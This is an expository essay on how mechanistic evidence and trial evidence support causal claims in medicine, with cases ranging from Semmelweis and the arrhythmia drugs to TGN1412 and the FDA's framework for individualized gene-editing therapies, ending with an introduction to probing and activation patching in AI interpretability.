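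Reasoning from starting probabilities gives the same answer without a special rule about mechanisms. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that such a prayer works, and the trial's result is twenty times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Her probability rises to about 1 in 50,000. Her starting figure came from knowledge of how the world works, just as the starting figure for bismuth came from knowledge of elements. This suggests that evidence about mechanisms changes how much other evidence a causal claim needs, and that a mechanism doesn't always have to be established first.

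### Childbed fever in Vienna

Supporters of the thesis also appeal to history, especially to the work of Ignaz Semmelweis. In the 1840s he worked in a Vienna hospital with two maternity wards. Medical students, who also dissected corpses, trained in the first ward, and midwives trained in the second. By his own figures, 11.4% of the mothers in the first ward died in 1846, against 2.8% in the second. In 1847 he made the students disinfect their hands with a chlorine solution, and in 1848 about 1.3% of mothers died in each ward.

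Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's conclusion that contamination caused childbed fever. He thought that decaying animal matter entered the mothers' blood, but the leading theory was that bad air spread disease, and his critics found his mechanism implausible. Russo and Williamson point out that doctors came to accept the link only once germ theory had supplied a mechanism.

Clarke and colleagues find the same pattern in the cholera outbreak of 1892, which struck Hamburg but largely spared neighbouring Altona. Altona lay downstream and received Hamburg's sewage in its river water, but it filtered the water through sand. The comparison did not persuade everyone that the filters were responsible. Robert Koch then had bacteria counted before and after filtering and found that the filters removed them, and his view prevailed. The evidence on anthrax came in the opposite order. Koch and Louis Pasteur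 had learned a great deal about how the bacillus spreads before Pasteur tested a vaccine on sheep in 1881. All 25 unvaccinated sheep died, and 24 of the 25 vaccinated ones stayed healthy.

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, objects that these cases show what persuaded people, not what ought to have persuaded them. If Semmelweis's colleagues were right to wait for a mechanism, then doctors today would still be right to dismiss disinfection if germ theory had never been developed, however many hospitals had tried it successfully. Few epidemiologists would accept that. The mechanism Semmelweis proposed was also wrong, so it cannot be part of anyone's reason for believing him now. Modern readers find him convincing because deaths fell when the students disinfected their hands.

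Broadbent also argues that a demand for mechanisms favours the ones people already know about. The bad-air theory supplied a mechanism, which helped doctors to dismiss better evidence. Similarly, researchers had worked out in detail how acid damages the stomach lining, but their account left out *Helicobacter pylori*, the cause that doctors could most usefully remove. Many doubted that bacteria could survive in the acid.

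His most general objection is a regress. If nobody can know that A causes B without first finding the mechanism, the same must apply to every causal step inside the mechanism. The search either never ends or ends at steps that have no underlying mechanism, and in both cases nobody knows that anything causes anything. This argument succeeds against a demand to identify the mechanism in every case, but it is much weaker against Williamson's thesis, which allows trials to establish that some mechanism exists without identifying it.

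Williamson also separates establishing a claim from acting on it. Disinfecting hands is cheap, so a hospital could reasonably have started before anyone had established that it worked. Doing so would have saved the mothers, but if doctors can act before a claim is established, the thesis gives them little guidance on what to do. Broadbent agrees that a causal claim in epidemiology asserts that some mechanism exists. He and Williamson seem to disagree mainly about whether strong figures alone can establish such a claim in practice, and the Vienna figures suggest that they can. Deaths in the first ward fell by almost nine-tenths after a deliberate change and came level with those in the second, which few rival explanations could account for.

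### Smoking and the weaker thesis

Smoking is a harder case for supporters of the thesis. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, after considering whether something else, such as an inherited tendency, might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Researchers at the time knew that smoke contains many chemicals and that some chemicals cause tumours, but they had not traced the steps from a cigarette to a tumour.

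A supporter could reply that nobody had really established the claim by then, but this sets the standard so high that governments would have been right to treat the question as open. They could also reply that the population studies had already established that a mechanism existed. This is consistent, but people then infer the mechanism from the figures, so it adds no separate check on them.

Donald Gillies, who wrote the 2013 paper with Clarke, has proposed a weaker thesis that requires an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism. This fits the smoking case, since general knowledge about carcinogens made a mechanism plausible. But it creates a new problem for supporters who hold, as Russo and Williamson do, that a causal claim explains a disease by pointing to a mechanism that exists. On that view, "smoking causes cancer" implies that there is a mechanism, so establishing the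 causal claim also establishes that a mechanism exists. Supporters therefore have to choose between a strong thesis that seems wrong about smoking and a weak one that seems inconsistent with their account of explanation.

They can avoid this problem by distinguishing what an investigator needs before establishing a causal claim from what follows once it is established. The Royal College could establish that smoking causes cancer while the mechanism was only plausible. It was then entitled to conclude that some mechanism existed, and researchers could look for it. This keeps the account of explanation but gives up the most distinctive part of the original thesis, that a mechanism must be established first.

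Others hold that either kind of evidence can be enough. Aspirin and anaesthesia suggest that evidence of outcomes can suffice without a known mechanism. Conversely, Broadbent is certain that oxygen is a cause of every car crash because he knows how engines and human lungs work, and he needs no statistics about crashes. That seems right, but his knowledge of engines comes from many experiments in which people changed a component and watched the result. Knowing how engines and lungs work also supports only the claim that oxygen plays some part in crashes. A doctor usually wants to know whether a drug does more good than harm, and knowing the mechanism seldom settles that.

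### The drugs that suppressed the warning sign

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress these beats, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three such drugs, including encainide and flecainide.

The investigators first gave the drugs openly to find patients who responded. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they accepted only those in whom at least one drug suppressed 80% to 90% of the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The first step of the mechanism had therefore already worked in every patient in the comparison.

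NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the deaths after an average of ten months for the two drugs that the investigators had to stop early.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. It is four times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 2.64 times as common on the drugs (95% interval 1.60 to 4.36).

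A doctor prescribing these drugs would have found it hard to notice the harm. Among twenty patients, she could expect about one extra death in ten months, and deaths in such patients were not surprising. Meanwhile, heart tracings from patient after patient would have provided confirming instances of the true claim that the drugs suppress extra beats. Milder problems would not have alerted her either, since fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were equally common in both groups.

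The reasoning behind the drugs had two gaps. The first was that nobody had shown that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed the beats and that patients with more of these beats died more often, but the beats might have been only a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death.

That gap could explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but not why more patients died. If the beats were only a sign, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged, so the drugs must also have done harm by another route. The trial provided strong evidence of this route but did not identify it, and *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) describes the mechanisms behind the extra deaths as unknown.

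Other treatments have failed in similar ways. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) reports that comparative studies later linked this advice to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Surgeons put small tubes called grommets into children's eardrums to drain fluid, but *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) reports that researchers now think the tubes do not help children with glue ear. Wilde blames incomplete knowledge and the appeal of a good story, which can persuade people to stop investigating.

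### Multiplying the links

A long chain can be weak even when every link in it looks strong. Suppose five steps connect a drug to survival, and each works in 90% of patients, independently of the others. The whole chain then works in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59% of patients. With ten such steps the figure is 35%. For a chain of five steps to work in 90% of patients, each step has to work in about 98%.

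The same calculation applies to an investigator's confidence. If she is 90% sure of each of five links, and learning that one was wrong would not change her confidence in the others, she should be only 59% sure that all five are right. But links are often not independent. If every link fails in the same 10% of patients, the chain works in 90% of patients, and if each link fails in a different 10%, it works in only 50%. Similarly, five links that all rest on one set of animal experiments may be right or wrong together.

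The calculation also leaves out the drug's other effects. Suppose 35 in every 1,000 patients would die without treatment, which was roughly the placebo rate in the arrhythmia trial. A drug whose chain works 59% of the time could save about 21 of them. If the drug also kills 3% of patients in another way, that is about 30 deaths, nine more than it prevents. Better evidence for the five known links would not reveal this. A trial that counts deaths would, because it measures the combined result of all the drug's effects, including those nobody has thought of.

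### Grading the evidence, and settling disagreements

In 2010, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson proposed standards for when reasoning from mechanisms should count as evidence. The chain of mechanisms must run without gaps from the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients. Anyone using such reasoning must also take into account that each step works only some of the time and that the treatment may have other effects.

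The philosophers behind the EBM+ movement want evidence-based medicine to assess mechanisms alongside trials. Parkkinen and colleagues add that a mechanism must operate in enough patients to explain the size of the correlation. They also want reviewers to examine the evidence for a mechanism explicitly, whether it comes from laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies or animal studies. The table applies these standards to what was known about the arrhythmia drugs before the trial.

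| Question | What good evidence would include | The arrhythmia drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chain complete? | A test of every step, up to the outcome patients care about | The last step, from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths, was untested |
| How often does each step work? | Rates in patients like those who will get the treatment | Known for the first step only |
| What else does the treatment do? | A search for harmful or opposing effects | The fatal side path was unknown |
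| Can the mechanism explain the size of the effect? | Steps that are strong and common enough | There was no established effect on deaths to explain |

Parkkinen and colleagues defend mechanistic evidence in this case by arguing that doctors relied on a story about arrhythmia, and that a proper assessment of it might have stopped them from recommending the drugs. This defence is too easy if it comes only after a treatment has failed, since critics can find a weakness in almost any mechanism in hindsight. Here, though, the missing step was visible in advance, and the trial was run to test it. The side path is more troubling, because a reviewer can ask whether anyone has looked for one but cannot grade evidence about one that nobody has imagined.

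When evidence of a mechanism conflicts with a trial result, an investigator should first check whether both concern the same outcome. The heart tracings and the death count were compatible, because the drugs suppressed the beats and also killed patients. Broadbent mentions a similar result for beta blockers given after surgery, which seemed to reduce deaths from heart attacks but increased deaths overall, partly through strokes. A doctor choosing a treatment should go by total deaths.

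If the conflict is real, she should ask which side has weaker support. The arrhythmia trial was large and randomised, and the reasoning against it had an untested link, so she should trust the trial. The prayer trial found a modest difference that would require causes to act backwards in time, so chance or an unnoticed error is a better explanation.

Sometimes the disagreement leads researchers to a better account of the mechanism, which then needs its own test. The drug dalcetrapib improved the balance of cholesterol in the blood but did not significantly reduce heart disease in a randomised trial. Researchers then analysed the patients' genes and found one group that seemed to benefit and another that seemed to be harmed. Parkkinen and colleagues thought in 2018 that this had produced a credible conclusion. A later trial, called dal-GenE, gave the drug or a placebo only to patients with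 the favourable genes. In 2022 its investigators reported slightly fewer heart attacks and other cardiac events on the drug, but chance could explain the difference.

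## Judging whether a mechanism holds in new cases

Suppose the field surgeon has established that maggots clean the soldiers' wounds by holding back infection. The colleague treating the burned old man still doesn't know whether they would do the same for him. She could put maggots on the burn and watch, but then she wouldn't need the evidence from the soldiers. If she doesn't examine the burn, she is only assuming that it resembles their wounds in the ways that matter.

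To extend a finding from study cases to target cases, an investigator needs to know that the same mechanism is at work in both. But if she knew the mechanism in the target cases that well, she could work out the effect from those cases alone. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks made a similar argument against animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996). They argued that an animal is a reliable model of a person only if the two do not differ in any way that affects the result, which nobody can know without studying people.

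One way to avoid this circularity is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This works for bismuth, because chemists have looked hard for differences between samples of an element, but it works badly for a new drug, where perhaps nobody has looked for such a reason. Williamson argues that his thesis about mechanisms accounts for extrapolation better than evidence-based medicine does, but anyone who demands evidence about the mechanism in the target cases needs a non-circular way to get it.

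### Comparing only the stages that might differ

Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. The investigator first works out the mechanism in the study cases, stage by stage. She then identifies the stages where the target cases are likely to differ in a way that would change the result, and compares only those stages. The method avoids the circle because she can know less about the target than about the study cases.

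His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on badly stored maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so results from the two animals support different conclusions about people. In all three species, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive form that can attach to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can neutralise the reactive form by attaching it to a small molecule called glutathione.

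| Stage | Rats | Mice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver enzymes make the reactive form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other enzymes neutralise it | Slowly | Very fast | Slowly |
| It damages DNA | A lot | Little | Yes, in people who eat contaminated food |
| Liver tumours follow | Often | Rarely | The question |

People resemble rats at the stage where rats and mice differ, so the rat is the better guide. Researchers could learn this without feeding people aflatoxin and waiting for tumours. They could study the enzymes in samples of human liver and look for damaged pieces of DNA in the urine of people who had already eaten mouldy food.

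Steel adds a shortcut for cases where the poison causes tumours only through DNA damage. Any earlier difference that affects tumour risk must then change the amount of damage, so an investigator can compare the damage without comparing the enzymes. The shortcut fails if the poison can also cause tumours without this damage.

To choose which stages to compare in this case, an investigator needs to know that species differ more in how they break down foreign chemicals than in what happens after DNA is damaged. Toxicologists learned this by comparing many chemicals in many species. Steel's investigator therefore relies on many earlier cases, as does the chemist with one sample of bismuth.

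The argument needs the rats as well as the human samples, because damaged DNA in someone's urine doesn't show that a tumour will follow. The rat studies provide the evidence for that step, and the human samples show that rats are the right animals to study. A critic can object that the circle has only become smaller, since the researcher still needs evidence from people and the rats seem unnecessary if that evidence is good enough. But the human evidence can be good enough to show that rats are the right animals without showing that the damage leads to tumours.

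Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson raised more practical objections in 2013. They pointed out that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and an investigator cannot compare a stage that nobody has discovered. Findings from tightly controlled laboratory conditions may also not hold outside them, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as they did with the arrhythmia drugs. They still thought knowledge of mechanisms could reduce the problem of extrapolation, though not remove it.

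The aflatoxin example is also easier than most. By the time Steel wrote, studies of exposed people had already linked the poison to liver cancer, so he knew which animal should prove the better model. The comparison also supports only the claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in people, and doesn't show how often it does. Qian and colleagues reported in 1994 that, among men they studied in Shanghai, those with signs of aflatoxin exposure alone had about 3 times the usual risk of liver cancer, those with hepatitis B infection alone about 7 times, and those with both about 59 times. Rats don't catch hepatitis B, so ordinary experiments on rats could not have revealed how dangerous the combination was.

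### Reweighting a trial for different patients

When a trial has measured an effect separately in different kinds of patient, its results can sometimes give a figure for a new population. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is legitimate, in papers published from 2011 onwards. The simplest form of their transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

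Here y is an outcome, such as recovery, and x is a treatment. The expression do(x) means that the treatment is set from outside, as by a coin toss in a trial, and the vertical bar means "given". So P(y | do(x)) is the probability of recovery if someone assigns the treatment. P refers to the trial population and P* to the target population, and z is a characteristic that differs between them, such as age group. Σ_z means adding up the results for every value of z.

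The investigator multiplies each age group's recovery rate in the trial by that group's share of the target population and adds the products. She does this once for patients given the drug and once for patients not given it, and the difference is the drug's effect in the target population. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of young and old patients, and a hospital where 80% of patients are old wants to use the drug.

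| | Young | Old | Trial (50% old) | Target (80% old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.42 |
| Recovery rate without it | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Effect of the drug | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

For example, the recovery rate with the drug in the target is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.42. The drug's average effect there, using the same weights, is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. A hospital that relied on the trial's average would expect one extra recovery for every 8 patients treated, but it should expect one for every 12 or 13.

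The estimate for the target is less precise than the trial's own average, because it depends mostly on the older patients, who made up only half the trial. With 400 patients, 100 for each combination of age and treatment, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points for the target and 4.7 for the trial's average.

A short derivation shows where the formula could go wrong. The rules of probability alone give

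P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | do(x))

Giving someone a drug does not change their age, so P\*(z | do(x)) equals P\*(z), the share of each age group in the target. The remaining step replaces P\*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z). It assumes that patients of the same age would have the same recovery rate in the target as in the trial, both with the drug and without it. Only knowledge of the patients and the drug can justify this assumption, because it does not follow from the rules of probability.

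Suppose the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 0.13 in old people with kidney disease and raises it by 0.07 in other old people. If 10% of the old patients in the trial had kidney disease, the average effect in old patients was 0.9 × 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.05, as in the table. If half the old patients in the target have kidney disease, the average effect in old patients there is −0.03, and the effect in the whole target is 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.016. Reweighting by age alone would still give 0.08. To get the right answer, the investigator has to know that kidney disease matters, have results for patients with and without it, and know how common it is in the target.

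The formula also requires the trial to include every group in the target. If the target includes people over eighty but the trial did not, there is no recovery rate to put in for them. The treatment and the outcome must also be the same in both. The treatment would differ if nurses in the trial reminded patients to take their tablets and nurses at the hospital did not.

Reweighting for the wrong variable can also make the result less accurate. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, language skills matter to the result only because they reflect age. If two cities have people of the same ages but one teaches languages better, the trial's average already applies to both. Reweighting by language skills would treat the people in one city as though they were older.

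Another mistake is to apply the formula to something the treatment changes, such as a patient's cholesterol after taking the drug. The share of patients with low cholesterol before treatment is then the wrong weight, because the drug will change that share.

The mathematics therefore shows which claim needs support, although it does not remove the extrapolator's circle. Mechanisms help by suggesting what to include. If the kidneys clear a drug from the blood, kidney disease is an obvious candidate and hair colour is not.

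### Five hundred times below the safe dose

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it to treat autoimmune diseases and a form of leukaemia. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated.

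Within about 90 minutes all six men were ill, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated them, reported that the men's immune systems had released a flood of inflammatory signals, known as a cytokine storm. Two other volunteers, who had received a placebo, stayed well. All six men survived, although one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

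The antibody works by attaching to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells. TeGenero had correctly found that the part of the receptor where the antibody attaches was the same in people and in the monkeys. But the species differed at a stage other than attachment, which this comparison didn't cover.

In 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues reported that one kind of T cell, which remembers past infections and reacts quickly, carries the receptor CD28 in people but not in the species of monkey that TeGenero used. In the laboratory, the antibody made the human cells release inflammatory signals, but it had no CD28 to attach to on the monkeys' cells.

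Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger, because they would have stayed well whether or not the drug was safe for people. Each healthy monkey therefore had a Bayes factor of about 1 on that question. The large safety margin didn't help much either. Dividing the dose by 500 protects people who are somewhat more sensitive than monkeys, but it can't be relied on when monkeys lack the harmful part of the mechanism. Later estimates suggested that even the small dose occupied about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors.

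TeGenero's tests on human cells before the trial did not reveal the danger, though different tests on human cells could have. Richard Stebbings and colleagues later found that the antibody had little effect on human blood cells in a dish when it was dissolved, but made them release the signals when it was fixed to a surface. This is a clear example of Howick, Glasziou and Aronson's worry about laboratory conditions.

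Even without hindsight, TeGenero had reason to pay particular attention to what happened after the antibody attached. T cells normally need two signals before they react, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. In 2007 European regulators advised companies with high-risk drugs to consider starting from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, instead of relying only on a fraction of the dose that animals tolerate. A later trial of the same antibody in Russia, under a new name, began at a thousandth of the London dose and did not cause a cytokine storm.

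### One baby's gene therapy

TGN1412 acted on a system with many kinds of cell, and researchers understood several of them poorly. A therapy that corrects one letter of DNA has fewer stages to compare, so regulators have started to ask how far evidence about one such therapy can support another.

KJ Muldoon was born in the United States in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. People with this condition lack a working liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia, a waste product from protein, into harmless urea. The ammonia can damage the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. One of KJ's mutations, Q335X, put a stop signal partway through the gene, so his cells could not make the whole enzyme from that copy.

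Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania gave KJ a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. A short piece of RNA, the guide, directs the editor to the right place, and tiny fat particles carry both into liver cells. KJ had his first dose in February 2025, when he was six months old, and two more by April. Kiran Musunuru and colleagues reported that in the seven weeks after the first dose, he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one nitrogen-removing medicine, even though he caught viral infections. They saw no serious side effects but said he needed longer follow-up.

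This is good evidence, but it is weaker than the evidence from the bead in the child's nose. The bead either came out or did not, while KJ's doctors decided how much protein and medicine to give him. They also did not take a liver sample, which would have been risky, so nobody measured how many of his cells the therapy had corrected. Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, reports that the therapy edited 42% of liver cells in mice.

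The mechanism is part of the reason to believe that the therapy helped the baby. Doctors knew which enzyme he lacked and why, and they had evidence that the editor could repair the gene. Without that knowledge, a few weeks of improvement in one baby would be much weaker evidence that the therapy worked.

### The FDA's five elements

Nobody can test a therapy in a randomised trial if only one known patient has the mutation it targets. In November 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, the head of its biologics centre, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such therapies and used KJ as their example. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026), lists five elements, and KJ's case shows what each involves.

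| What the framework involves | KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease | Q335X stops cells from making the whole enzyme |
| A therapy that targets the abnormality or a step close to it | The editor changes the faulty letter |
| A well-characterised course of the disease without treatment | Doctors knew what had happened to other babies with the deficiency |
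| Confirmation that the therapy reached or edited its target | Edited liver cells in mice, but no sample from KJ |
| Improvement in the patient's condition or the course of the disease | More protein and less medicine |

Despite its name, the framework requires much more than a plausible mechanism. The company must have evidence that the mutation plays a causal role in the disease before it treats anyone, and must explain why a randomised trial is not feasible. The FDA expects one well-controlled clinical study and confirming evidence, such as data showing that the therapy reached its target. BioSpace, another trade news site, reports that Teresa Buracchio, who directs the agency's neuroscience office, called these mechanisms "very plausible, or maybe even probable".

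The study can use a patient's own past, or records of untreated patients, instead of a control group. If the effect is dramatic, comes soon after treatment and was unlikely to happen by itself, the guidance accepts an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Glasziou and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about the bead. For a disease that gets worse slowly, the FDA says a company will probably need robust records of untreated patients. It also recommends observing patients before treatment to establish a baseline for each one.

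These requirements would have exposed some of the errors that misled doctors about the arrhythmia drugs. The framework requires better clinical outcomes as well as a plausible mechanism and proof that the drug acted. The arrhythmia drugs would have passed if only the last two were required.

The protection is weaker under accelerated approval, which the framework also allows. This route lets a company rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and extra heartbeats might once have seemed to be such a measurement. The FDA generally intends to require a confirmatory study to be under way before it grants such an approval, but that study may be hard to finish when there are only a handful of patients.

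Safety is harder to establish than benefit. If twenty patients receive an editing therapy and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The guidance acknowledges that safety data will be limited and says the agency may require companies to keep collecting them after approval.

### When a new version needs no new trial

The February draft covers more than single patients. People with the same disease often have different mutations in the same gene, and a company can often target another mutation by changing only its editor's guide. The FDA would let a company test several versions of the editor in one trial, and later add one that no patient in the trial had received. The company would have to show in laboratory cells that the added version edits the right place, and check whether it also edits DNA elsewhere.

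Peter Marks, a former head of the biologics centre, had described the idea in 2024. According to BioSpace, he said that editing therapies for different liver conditions could be 99.9% identical, and joked that companies could not visit the agency three billion times a year. The human genome has about three billion letters.

This is close to comparative process tracing. The fat particles, the editor and the type of cell stay the same, so the company compares only the stages that the new guide could change. Regulators have a much better basis for choosing those stages than TeGenero had, because the company knows exactly what it changed.

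On 27 October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on which versions can share one application. Its main idea is an "individualized feature space", the limits within which the editing parts of a product can vary. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), the draft covers only diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, and only sets of versions designed to achieve the same editing outcome. The company proposes the limits and must support them with clinical data and laboratory standards for activity and safety.

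In most cases, a new version that falls within the limits could then join an approved product on laboratory evidence alone, but only if people understand how laboratory results relate to what happens in patients well enough to predict one from the other. Akin reports that the FDA expects clinical data for any version where they don't.

Suppose a trial includes five versions that correct between 30% and 60% of cells in a dish, and patients improve on all of them. The result of a sixth version is fairly easy to predict if it corrects 45%, which is inside the tested range. It is harder to predict if the version corrects 15%, because the benefit might disappear somewhere below 30%. A company that wants wide limits therefore has a reason to include weaker versions in its trial, though it may be hard to justify giving them to patients.

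The shared parts also make the safety evidence stronger for some harms than for others. If four patients received each of the five versions and nobody had a serious reaction, the fat particles, which were the same for everyone, would have been tested in twenty patients. Unwanted edits depend on the guide, and each guide would have been tested in only four. Four patients without a serious reaction are still compatible with a risk of up to 53%, so the laboratory search for unwanted edits is very important. In April 2026 the agency published a separate draft on how to conduct such searches, according to BioSpace.

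A laboratory test compares the edits, but patients can differ in other ways. If one patient receives the therapy at six months old and another at ten years, the same correction may come too late to prevent brain damage in the older child, who may also react differently to the particles. In a June 2026 draft on reusing existing data to develop cell and gene therapies, the FDA (2026) asked companies for a scientific reason why the borrowed data apply to their own product and circumstances. Companies also need a reason to think the data apply to their patients.

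Some companies already have products that might fit. Beam Therapeutics is testing a base editor for several mutations that cause phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot break down part of the protein in food. BioSpace also names Prime Medicine, whose treatment for Wilson disease targets the most common mutation in North America and Europe and could be adapted for others. KJ's doctors want to run one trial for a group of disorders that, like his, affect the removal of ammonia. These disorders involve different genes, so the doctors would have to compare more than the guide, such as how many corrected cells each disorder requires and how each develops without treatment.

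### Too broad, too narrow or too unpredictable

Critics disagree about whether the framework covers too much or too little. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support its use for mutations found in one or a few people. In their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they warn against extending it in ways that would lower the standard of evidence. The February draft limits it to cases where a randomised trial is typically not feasible, but Makary and Prasad's article had suggested that common diseases could qualify too. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also object that the agency broke its own rules by announcing the policy in a journal before publishing a draft for comment.

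Their concern about common diseases seems right. The main reason for accepting so few patients is that there are no more to study, which isn't true when thousands of people have the disease.

Companies have mostly complained that the framework is too narrow. Few develop treatments for one person, and many work on diseases that affect hundreds. Dave Penake, the head of Saol Therapeutics, told BioSpace that it was unclear where the FDA would draw the line. His company has a treatment for a metabolic disorder that affects fewer than 1,000 Americans and has more than one genetic cause. He has an interest in a wider framework, since Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA rejected that treatment in September 2025. But his question is fair, because when a disease has several causes, it takes more evidence to show that one treatment acts on what is wrong in every patient.

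The standards may also be too expensive for the people most likely to make these therapies. Deanna Portero of the Orphan Therapeutics Accelerator, which develops treatments for rare diseases, told BioSpace that the agency wants manufacturing to nearly meet the standard for an approved product when clinical trials begin. Participants at an FDA workshop in May said that academic researchers could not meet the standards in the guidance. Relaxing them would make extrapolation less reliable, because laboratory results for one batch are a poor guide to the next if the batches differ.

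Others doubt that reviewers will follow the framework. Earlier in February 2026, the FDA rejected Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, partly because of concerns about its comparison with untreated patients and use of a biological measurement in place of a clinical outcome. Fierce Biotech pointed out that the framework accepts both kinds of evidence in principle. The decision could still be consistent with the framework, since records of untreated patients can be good enough for one disease and too poor for another. But when journalists asked, an FDA official said she could not discuss the reasons for particular rejections.

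The officials who created the framework have since left, Prasad days before the workshop in May and Makary about a week after it. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner, and Karim Mikhail, the biologics centre's temporary head, became its permanent head in September. They have continued the policy. The October draft appeared less than two weeks after they introduced a broader programme to make the agency's decisions on rare diseases more consistent, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*.

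Neither the February draft nor the October one binds the FDA or the companies, and there was no public sign of a final version of either by mid-November 2026. The agency set 27 November as the deadline for comments on the October draft. Company executives at a rare-disease meeting welcomed the agency's promises of flexibility but wanted to see them carried out in its decisions, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

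## Finding what causes a behaviour inside one AI model

Researchers can read and change any number an AI model computes, which gives them much better access to its insides than KJ Muldoon's doctors had to his liver. They still have to find out whether something inside the model causes a behaviour or only accompanies it.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which calculate new lists from the old ones. The numbers it computes for a particular input are its *activations*. The settings that control the calculations, called *weights*, start at random values, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Nobody decides in advance what an activation will stand for. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out what activations stand for.

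A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, researchers could take film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, record the model's activations on each, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels. It is trained to describe the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the activations from that description. Researchers, or another language model, name each feature after the texts that activate it most.

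Researchers can also change the activations. They *ablate* a component by replacing its activations with zeros, an average or values from unrelated text. In *activation patching*, they save activations from one run, such as a positive review, and insert them into a run on a negative review to see whether the output changes. They use these tests to look for a *circuit*, a set of components that carry out a particular computation together. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that features describe activations in isolation, while a circuit also describes how components affect one another. Features correspond to the parts of a biological mechanism, and circuits add the causal links between them.

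### Film reviews at three levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from Judea Pearl: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a single input. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

An invented model that labels film reviews as positive or negative illustrates the differences. Three of its activations, A, B and C, are each 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. It outputs "positive" if A or B is 1, and nothing later in the model uses C. The researchers have to discover all of this.

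| Level | Question | Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does C go with sentiment? | Train a probe on C | Sentiment can be predicted from C | Whether the output depends on C |
| Intervention | Does changing A change the output? | Patch A from positive reviews into negative ones | This edit changes the output on reviews like these | Whether there are other routes, and whether A stands for sentiment |
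| Counterfactual | Would this review have had a different output if A and B had been 0? | Rerun the review with both set to 0 | This edit would have changed this output | What happens on other reviews, and what the edit means |

A probe on C would be right about every review, although the output does not depend on C. C and the output agree because the same earlier calculation sets A, B and C, which is confounding.

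Testing the probe on more reviews would not show whether the output depends on C. The probe will be right about the next review either way, so each success has a Bayes factor of 1 and favours neither possibility. More reviews would only give a more precise estimate of how well C predicts sentiment. The evidence would be somewhat more persuasive if the probe also matched the model's mistakes, but an earlier calculation could produce both the mistakes and the matching activations.

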